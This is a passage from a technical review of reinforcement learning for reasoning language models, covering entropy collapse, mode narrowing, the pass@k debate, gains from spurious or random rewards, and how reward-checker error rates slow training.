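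Researchers track this narrowing with policy entropy, a measure of how varied the model's sampled outputs are. If *s* is the text so far and *a* a possible next token, the entropy at that point is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi\mid s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy of the policy is the average entropy of its token choices, taken over many tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.20, and if they are 99% and 1%, it is 0.06.

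Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models on mathematics and programming without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the drop and 76% of the gain in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a steadier fall in a search agent's entropy, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

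To explain the drop, Cui and colleagues start from the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In a simplified model where every token has its own logit, a policy gradient update with learning rate η changes the logit of token *a* by η times its probability times its advantage *A*(*s*, *a*). To a first approximation, entropy then changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal{H}\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\;\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

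The covariance is positive when the likelier tokens also tend to earn more, and entropy then falls. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and followed the measured fall in entropy closely. It was largest on easy problems, where the responses the model favors are usually right. (The formula leaves out a second-order term, derived by Chen and colleagues, that can change entropy even under random rewards.)

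Some of this narrowing is useful. *BODHI* (2026), which tested models on mazes, notes that part of the drop in entropy could come from models giving less probability to invalid continuations.

Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve fitted the relation between entropy and the test score *R*:

$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal{H}}+b$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. The score can't exceed *b* − *a*, which it reaches when entropy is zero. Using only the first 36 training steps, the team predicted the Qwen2.5 models' scores over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

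The team cautioned that the relation may not be universal, and later work supports this. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising while entropy stayed near that level, and ended higher than in a run without the bonus. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 to +0.63. The curve therefore seems to describe runs in which nothing keeps entropy from falling, not a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

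High entropy isn't a reliable sign of progress either. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes that entropy can rise because a model spreads its probability over invalid outputs. In the runs examined by *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), entropy consistently rose when rewards collapsed.

### A sound strategy and a sloppy one

Suppose a model has two strategies for solving a problem. It tries a sound one 5% of the time and gets the right answer in 90% of those attempts. It tries a sloppy one the other 95% of the time and gets the right answer in 60% of those. If *p* is the share of attempts that use the sound strategy, the average reward is 0.6 + 0.3*p*, so training should raise *p* to 1.

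The pull in that direction is weak at first. Let a single parameter *z* set the log-odds of the sound strategy, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). When *z* rises slightly, *p* rises by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so the expected update to *z* is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\times 0.3$$

This is 0.014 when *p* is 5% and 0.075 when *p* is 50%. Converting the change in *z* back into a change in *p* multiplies it by *p*(1 − *p*) again, so the share grows about 28 times as fast at 50% as at 5%.

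About 66% of groups of eight (0.95<sup>8</sup>) contain no sound attempt. Such a group doesn't shift the balance between the strategies, because its advantages all belong to sloppy attempts and add up to zero, so the pushes for and against choosing the sloppy strategy cancel. The group can still make the model better at the sloppy strategy, because it reinforces the sloppy attempts that worked over those that failed. If that raises the sloppy strategy's success rate from 60% to 85%, the gap between the two strategies' success rates shrinks from 0.3 to 0.05, and the pull towards the sound strategy falls to a sixth of what it was.

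Most of the remaining groups contain exactly one sound attempt. If four of the other seven attempts are right, the sound attempt gets an advantage of +0.77 under GRPO if it succeeds and −1.00 if it fails. The sound strategy fails one time in ten. Suppose the updates are so large that one early failure cuts its share of attempts from 5% to 1%. Then 92% of groups contain no sound attempt, and the expected update drops from 0.014 to 0.003. The sound strategy is still better, but the model now tries it too rarely to produce much evidence of that.

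With small updates, the noise averages out if the strategy comes up often enough. At a share of 5%, and without division by the standard deviation, the expected total shift reaches twice its typical random error after about 24 groups. At 1%, it takes about 120. A method that applies to thousands of problems can get that many groups in a single batch, but a trick that works on only one problem may never get them. For example, in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained for eight passes over their problems, which gives each problem eight groups.

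### When the more common strategy pulls ahead

With only two strategies, as in the example, the expected update always favors the better one, but this can change when the model also has worse options to abandon. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studies several correct solutions that all earn the same reward. In its model, as in Cui and colleagues' formula, each solution has its own logit, and the update to that logit is proportional to the solution's current probability. A solution that is slightly more probable than the others therefore gets a larger update, which widens the gap. Once a solution's probability is far below one over the group size, the model seldom samples it and it is unlikely to recover.

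The same formula can favor a worse strategy. Suppose the model uses the sound strategy, which succeeds 90% of the time, in 5% of its attempts and the sloppy one, which succeeds 60% of the time, in 60%. The other 35% go to an approach that never works. The average reward is then 0.405. The sound strategy's logit rises in proportion to 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.405), or 0.025, and the sloppy one's in proportion to 0.60 × (0.6 − 0.405), or 0.117. As the failing approach becomes less likely, most of its share of attempts shifts to the sloppy strategy. The sloppy strategy's advantage over the average disappears as the average reward nears 0.6, and only then can the sound strategy catch up, if the model still samples it.

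Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a milder conclusion about GRPO. In their model, the update to the log-odds is not proportional to the current probability, so equally successful solutions keep their relative shares on average. In the example with three strategies, the sound one would gain on the sloppy one from the start. Neither model describes a language model exactly, because a language model uses the same parameters for all strategies and has no separate logit for each.

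They do agree that an outcome reward does nothing to preserve variety among correct solutions, so chance can decide which one training settles on. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads or dies out by luck. The random fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the group size. When Lochab and colleagues started a toy model with equal probabilities for its correct outputs, GRPO still settled on an arbitrary one.

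d'Aliberti and colleagues observed the narrowing in real language models. They built problems with many valid solutions, such as ways to color a graph, and a checker that identifies which solution a response contains. They then measured the chance that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions. After reinforcement learning, this chance was lower in 14 of 15 comparisons for Qwen2.5-3B. On the Python tasks, the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and in one setting it solved only 22 that way afterwards.

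Leading commercial models also vary little in their solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of 128 graph-coloring problems. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but they produced an average of only 1.16 different colorings per graph. The study had no earlier versions of the model for comparison, so it can't show whether outcome rewards caused this lack of variety.

### The dispute over pass@*k*

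If training eliminates rare strategies, a trained model should gain less than its base model from extra attempts. Pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, can show this. For example, a base model might solve one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to 0.01%, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%.

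Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily declined. The team concluded that training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but reduces the number of problems it can solve at all.

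Lower entropy explains only part of this. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@*k* improved slightly but remained below the base model's. The six algorithms they compared, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, produced similar results. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's responses raised its pass@*k* at every number of attempts.

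Wen and colleagues replied that pass@*k* also counts correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, and that the trained model stays ahead on their stricter CoT-Pass@*K*. Both teams tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO on AIME 2024, so their disagreement on that test is about which correct answers to count. Wen and colleagues also cite another team that found gains in ordinary pass@*k* at up to 1,024 attempts.

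Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read chains of thought by hand. On the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These checks show that the base model's successes are not all luck, but they cover too few competition problems to show which model can solve more of them soundly. The programming results are harder for Wen and colleagues to explain, because a program seldom passes a full set of unit tests by chance.

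*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines which problems a model loses the ability to solve. It treats each problem as a mixture of a correct mode, which has probability *w* under the base model, and an incorrect one. Training eventually commits the model to one of the two. If that is the correct mode, pass@*k* on the problem rises by (1 − *w*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If it is the incorrect mode, pass@*k* falls by 1 − (1 − *w*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *w* at 1% and 256 attempts, pass@*k* can rise by 8 percentage points or fall by 92.

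Groups with no right answer have no direct effect on the model. According to Zhou, updates from other problems keep changing the shared parameters in the meantime, and the correct mode can fade before the model samples it often enough to reinforce it. The losses should therefore fall on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Right answers to easier problems are already common, so they are unlikely to disappear, and the base model rarely solves harder problems in the first place.

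Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems in three GRPO runs. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, pass@256 on the boundary problems fell by 39 points, but the counts behind this figure are inconsistent. One table lists an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model solved and the trained model did not, while another lists only 201 such losses among problems of every kind. The losses occur where the theory predicts, but their size is uncertain.

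Zhou's correct mode also includes every response with the right answer, however the model reached it. Luck plays a larger part on hard problems, so some of the lost successes may have been flawed solutions not worth keeping.

### Keeping rare strategies alive

The simplest remedy is to raise the upper clipping limit. Under the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% stops contributing to an update once it reaches 1.2%. A token at 90% never reaches its limit, which would be 108%. Upper clipping therefore mainly restricts increases in the probability of rare tokens, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it lowers entropy. DAPO raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one unchanged. Jin and colleagues found that this prevented the collapse and even increased entropy.

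Cui and colleagues instead restrict the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random 0.02% of tokens out of the update, chosen from those with high covariance. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest covariance in the update but penalizes changes to their probabilities. The team compared both with the wider limit on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | Average score, Qwen2.5-32B |
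|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with wider upper clipping | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The wider limit helped early on, but training later became unstable. On the larger model, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 21.8 to 35.6 and lowered the MATH-500 score from 84.2 to 77.2. An ordinary entropy bonus was difficult to tune. A small weight had little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and one in between stabilized entropy but did not beat the other methods.

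These methods all act on tokens, but a model can vary its wording while repeating one strategy. Lochab and colleagues therefore give more weight to whole correct responses that the model considers unlikely and less to likely ones, keeping the total weight the same. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 by up to 10 percentage points, while single-attempt accuracy stayed competitive. *STARE* (2026) argues against weighting whole responses, because tokens in the same response can have opposite effects on entropy.

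Before training on a problem, Zhou's remedy samples eight responses from the base model. If at least one is right, GRPO proceeds as usual. Otherwise, training uses only a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior on that problem. The penalty applied to about 70% of the problems. Single-attempt accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary GRPO, and pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3%. In single runs, applying a KL penalty or an entropy bonus to every problem also raised pass@256, to between 70% and 71%, but lowered single-attempt accuracy. Stopping after 300 of the 1,000 updates gave the same single-attempt accuracy as the full run and a pass@256 of 70.2%.

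d'Aliberti and colleagues store one correct response for each distinct solution the model finds and keep training on all the stored responses equally. A solution that the model found once then gets as much practice from the store as one it found a hundred times. Across three model sizes and five kinds of task, this improved both accuracy and variety.

Their checker verifies the solutions themselves, so the store contains only valid ones. With a checker that compares only final answers, the same method would also store flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer. The response that treats 15 as a prime and still reaches 77 would count as a new strategy, and the model would keep practicing it. Lochab and colleagues' weighting has the same weakness, since it would give a rare flawed solution more credit than a common sound one.

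## Why random rewards sometimes raise test scores

An outcome reward is partly connected to the quality of reasoning, because sound chains of thought usually reach the right answer more often than flawed ones. Researchers can test how much a model's improvement depends on this connection by breaking it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on rewards that had little, no or even a negative relation to correctness. One of these rewards, a coin toss, helped one model nearly as much as rewarding right answers did.

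That model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had specialized in mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The team trained it for 300 steps with each of these rewards:

| Reward | Which responses earn it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
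| Incorrect label | Those that match the most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything at all in the answer box | 13.8 |

The gains varied by model and by test. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved clearly only when rewarded for correct answers, and Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under spurious rewards. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with coin-toss rewards and 15.3 with rewards for correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

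### Why coin tosses should not help

Suppose coin tosses give four responses the rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite tosses (0, 1, 0 and 1) are just as likely and reverse every sign, so each response's advantage averages zero. In the example with the primes below 20, training would raise the probability of each list as often as it lowered it, whether the list was correct or falsely counted 15 as prime.

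When a coin toss decides the rewards, most of a good model's rewarded responses are right, but so are most of its penalized ones. The two effects cancel, so the model's accuracy alone doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, calculate both the average and the spread of the update. For a fair coin and a group of *G* responses, the gradient estimate *ĝ* for one problem has

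$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=0,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F$$

where *F* (the Fisher information) measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's responses are to each direction of change in its parameters. The updates cancel on average, but any single run still wanders, and the model and the problems determine which directions it wanders in most. One run can therefore end far above or below its starting score by chance.

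If random rewards raise test scores on average over many runs, either another part of the algorithm pushes the updates in a consistent direction, or random steps raise the score more easily than they lower it.

### A habit of writing code

Qwen2.5-Math-7B cannot run code, but it often writes a Python program in its chain of thought and then writes what the program would print. When Shao and colleagues gave it a problem about the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places, and concluded that the answer was 3√13.

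Before training, 65% of the model's responses to MATH-500 contained code. Of those responses, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. (One table in the paper gives 35% for the rest, but only 28% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) During training with random rewards, the share of responses containing code rose as high as 95.6%.

After 150 steps of training with coin-toss rewards, the model solved 325 of the 500 problems, up from 247. The team found that 64 of the 78 additional right answers came from the 142 problems where the model had switched from words to code, on which its right answers rose from 34 to 98. On the 268 problems where it used code both times, right answers fell from 164 to 155, so the model was using code reasoning more often but had not become better at it.

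Shao and colleagues also changed the coding habit directly by making the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so strengthening a coding habit does not help a model when the habit isn't useful.

In another test, the team withheld the reward from any response that contained the word "python". The format reward then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect-label reward raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Code use therefore does not explain all of the gains, and the team mentions a reduction in repetitive text as another possible cause.

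Incorrect labels also carry more information than random rewards. Many of them are close to the right answer, so matching one can require mostly correct reasoning. A response must state a readable answer to match a label, so the reward also works as a format reward.

### Whether clipping strengthens the habit

Clipping could explain why random rewards favor what the model already does. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the original probability, a token at 90% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, but a negative advantage stops lowering it at 72%. Clipping therefore limits only decreases in this token's probability, and random rewards make the token more likely on balance. A token at 10% can reach both limits, at 8% and 12%.

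Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. Two of them left only one update per batch, so clipping never activated. With clipping, random rewards raised scores by about 21 points and led the model to write more code. Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable gain over 650 steps, although scores rose in some runs with other random seeds and fell in others. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but gave clipping as the explanation in the 2026 revision.

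Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the effect to the training algorithm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on random rewards with four methods. The two that follow the policy gradient more closely left its accuracy roughly unchanged. PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping, changed it considerably. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start.

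Chen and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they repeated the experiment several times with the settings from *Spurious Rewards*. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping was active on at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The calculation isn't decisive, because it compares the typical sizes of the two parts. Under random rewards the larger part averages zero, while a small push in a constant direction adds up. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence. Mao and colleagues also saw gains in a series of 55 runs in which no token reached a clipping limit. Clipping does favor likely tokens, as the toy problem shows, but it isn't necessary for a gain.

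Clipping has a clearer effect on entropy. In Chen and colleagues' runs with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They explain the rise with a formula for unclipped updates. For a choice between two options where one has probability β, the expected change in entropy is, to a first approximation, a negative number times

$$\Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

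This is positive when the more likely option has a probability below about 82%, so random rewards make the choice more lopsided on average. Above that, it is negative, and they make the choice more even.

Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy fell and in others where it rose, so greater confidence alone does not explain the gains. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on harder problems from past AIME exams, accuracy drifted without meaningful improvement over 20 passes through the data.

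### Problems the model had already seen

MATH-500 has been public for years, and Qwen2.5 may have memorized parts of it during its original training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the beginning of each problem. Given "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word (it asks how many values of *n* make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power) and gave the right answer, 7.

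With the first 60% of each problem, the results were:

| Model and test | Reproduced the rest exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues used the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a newer test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025, and its gains from random rewards followed the same pattern.

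Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long arithmetic expressions generated with random numbers, so that it could not rely on memorized answers. Only correct rewards brought steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined the model's accuracy. They conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500, arguing that a strong model should also have improved on new problems.

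That argument is stronger against a general benefit of mathematical strength than against the explanation from habits. Evaluating a long expression is a narrow task, and the model may have had no better method to switch to. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped writing code when they retold the problems with a different story. They suspect that its original training text contained many solutions with code. This kind of familiarity falls between memorizing an answer and being able to solve a new problem.

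Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first measured perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to the model, as the model trained on incorrect labels. On MATH-500, perplexity fell for the answers but rose for the full text. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

The team then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the right answers. The copying worked well up to layer 20, but its effect dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues think that the model triggers a memorized answer in layers 18 to 20 and that the later layers adapt to that signal. They could raise or lower performance on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons there.

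These experiments locate a change that affects the answers, but they are weaker evidence that the change is memory retrieval. The team treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model solved by switching to a better method would also count as leaked under this rule. One of their two main test sets was Minerva, where the spurious gains were large. Yet in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.37% of the Minerva problems when given the first 60% of the text, about as low as on LiveMathBench.

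Scores on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues think this gain may come from better formatting or from abilities the model already had. Contamination therefore probably explains part of the gain on MATH-500, but not every gain from spurious rewards.

### Whether stronger models benefit more

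Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to models that are already accurate. Take a group of *G* responses of which *n<sub>c</sub>* are right. Add up the advantages of the right responses, without dividing by the standard deviation. With correct rewards, this total credit is *n<sub>c</sub>*(1 − *n<sub>c</sub>*/*G*). The damage Δ is the amount by which coin tosses reduce it, and

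$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

As Chen and colleagues point out, the expected damage shrinks as more responses are right, but only once more than half are, because the formula treats right and wrong responses alike. In a group of 16, the expected damage peaks at 4 when 8 responses are right and is 3 when either 12 or 4 are right. The expected damage would therefore be as small for a model that is nearly always wrong as for one that is nearly always right.

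The expected damage also equals the credit that correct rewards would have given, so coin-toss rewards cancel all of that credit on average, whatever the model's accuracy. An accurate model loses less only because it had less to gain from correct rewards. The formula is equivalent to saying that random advantages average zero, and it can't explain why accuracy would rise.

Chen and colleagues also split the damage by source. When most responses are right, a smaller share of the damage comes from groups in which rewarded wrong responses outnumber unrewarded right ones, but this does not change the total.

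The variance may explain why training is steadier for some models. Chen and colleagues observed smoother curves for models that started near 70% accuracy than for models that started near 50%. But if every problem had the average success rate, going from 50% to 70% would reduce the standard deviation of the damage by only 8%. The reduction is larger if the stronger model solves many problems nearly every time.

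Chen and colleagues' experiments partly fit the idea that a model's strength matters. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's responses rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, then collapsed around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way, although Shao and colleagues had found that it gained on MATH-500 after a slow start. Chen and colleagues take the Llama result as evidence against contamination as the explanation, but they note that the original Llama model and the stronger model also show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

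### Training two checkpoints on identical coin tosses

Mao and colleagues suggest that the gains depend on dormant ability, meaning skills that a model has acquired but does not yet use reliably. They compared two checkpoints, or saved versions, from the original training of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of the main stage, which used mostly web text. The other came 5 billion tokens later, after the developers had switched to a selected mix of data that included grade-school word problems. The earlier checkpoint solved 2.5% of 200 newly generated word problems, and the later one solved 13.5%.

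Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses, and the software assigned random rewards to them. The team then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination:

| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Best run, final accuracy | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 14.0% | +2.9 |
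| Later checkpoint | Later | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Both checkpoints learned from the same responses with the same rewards, so the number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference, which must depend on something about the model itself.

The best runs are poor evidence of the typical effect of random rewards, because picking them out requires knowing the right answers. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points. All 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each on average. The later checkpoint's score could also rise much further than it could fall, since no run could lose more than 13.5 points. A few lucky runs can therefore produce a positive average even if the updates have no tendency to raise scores.

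Results were just as uneven when the checkpoints trained on their own fresh responses. The checkpoint from the end of the main stage gained a mean of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. The later checkpoint gained a mean of 26.8 points from random rewards, mostly because of four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. If random rewards reveal dormant ability, they do so inconsistently, because across 12 checkpoints from the second stage of training, their mean effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

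The word problems were new, so the model could not have recalled their answers, though it had practiced similar ones. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on its own line. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model cannot learn arithmetic from meaningless questions, so the successful runs must have drawn on skills it already had. Mao and colleagues allow that the mechanism could be superficial, such as a more reliable way of writing out answers.

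Their runs with random rewards, unlike those with correct rewards, also included a small extra term that lowers the probability of the tokens the model has just sampled. The team acknowledges that this term may keep the complete update from averaging to zero.

### A low starting score

Part of the gain may arise because the original model was tested under unfavorable settings. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven prominent papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below those from official or standardized evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did under better test settings. *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while standardized evaluations put it at about 64%. The coin-toss run ended at 70.8%, so most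 of its gain could come from learning to handle the test format.

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when they wrapped each problem in the official chat template, the fixed text that marks the parts of a conversation. The base model had not learned to work with this template, so much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template.

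The model is also unusually sensitive to other changes in prompt wording. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original paper, adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points without any training.

A comparison with a better starting score isn't entirely fair unless the trained model is tested under the same improved settings, which might raise its score too. But these results show that changing the prompt can produce most of the gain that random rewards do.

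The explanations are partly compatible. A model with a low starting score has more room to improve, and training could raise the score through better formatting, more frequent use of code or recalled answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in reward checking, describes the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

Random rewards can raise scores even though they cannot identify good reasoning, so a higher score after training is not enough to show that the reward credited sound steps. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. If the effects simply add up, only those 7.7 points are due to information about which answers were right.

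Under correct rewards, the share of responses containing code rose quickly at first, as it did under spurious rewards, but then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words. The final scores alone do not show this difference. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test new training methods on several model families and include a run with spurious rewards for comparison.

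## How much reward error training tolerates

Most real rewards are more accurate than a coin toss but still imperfect, because checkers misread some answers and answer keys contain errors. The damage depends on how often these errors occur and whether they are random or consistently favor the same wrong answers.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a checker rewards a wrong response with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*, regardless of anything else in the response. Right responses then earn the reward with probability 1 − *b* and wrong ones with probability *a*. The difference is

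$$J=(1-b)-a=1-a-b$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that rewards right and wrong responses equally often.

If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the mean reward is *a* + *Jp*. Subtracting it from the average reward of each kind of response gives the average advantages, before any division by the standard deviation:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{right}]=J(1-p),\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{wrong}]=-Jp$$

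With a perfect checker, these would be 1 − *p* and −*p*, so random errors multiply both by *J* and shrink the expected gradient by the same factor.

For *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, *J* is 0.7. If the model is right 40% of the time, right responses get an average advantage of +0.42 instead of +0.60, and wrong ones get −0.28 instead of −0.40. Training still pushes in the same direction, but 30% more weakly. The random variation in the rewards does not shrink with the signal, so the model needs about twice as many responses (1/0.7²) for an equally reliable update.

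On hard problems, GRPO makes this loss worse because it divides rewards by their standard deviation σ. Hou argues that GRPO cancels the loss, since subtracting the mean and dividing by σ undoes any rescaling of the rewards, but random errors rescale only the average reward. Each reward is still 0 or 1, so σ does not shrink by *J*. *Rate or Fate?* derives the gap between right and wrong responses under GRPO as *J*/σ. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the errors in the example raise σ from 0.22 to 0.34, which cuts the gap to 45% of its error-free value. About 70% of the rewarded responses to that problem are wrong.

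For large groups and small updates, the paper describes the success rate over time *t* by

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If *J* is positive, the success rate rises towards 1. If *J* is zero, it has no systematic direction. If *J* is negative, wrong answers take over. When the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with different error rates, accuracy on separate problems changed direction at *J* = 0, as predicted. The collapse that Wu and colleagues saw when they rewarded only wrong answers (*J* = −1) fits too.

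The paper concludes that random errors affect the rate of learning but not its "fate", and that training takes roughly 1/*J* times as long. Solving its equation gives a larger delay. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, going from 50% to 90% accuracy takes 1.7 times as many steps as with a perfect checker, and reaching 99% takes 3.3 times as many. With a perfect checker, σ is small when few answers in a group are wrong, so those answers get large penalties. Rejecting some right answers keeps σ high, which weakens the penalties.

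Real training runs also end before the model reaches its limit. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the Python model in *Rate or Fate?* scored 20.8 without reward errors. At *J* = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were right answers rejected and 14.6 when most were wrong answers accepted. Dividing by σ could explain the difference, because accepting wrong answers increases the spread of the rewards more when most answers are wrong. A KL penalty can also make the final accuracy depend on *J*, since it keeps the model from reaching the best policy.

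### Flawed solutions as reward errors

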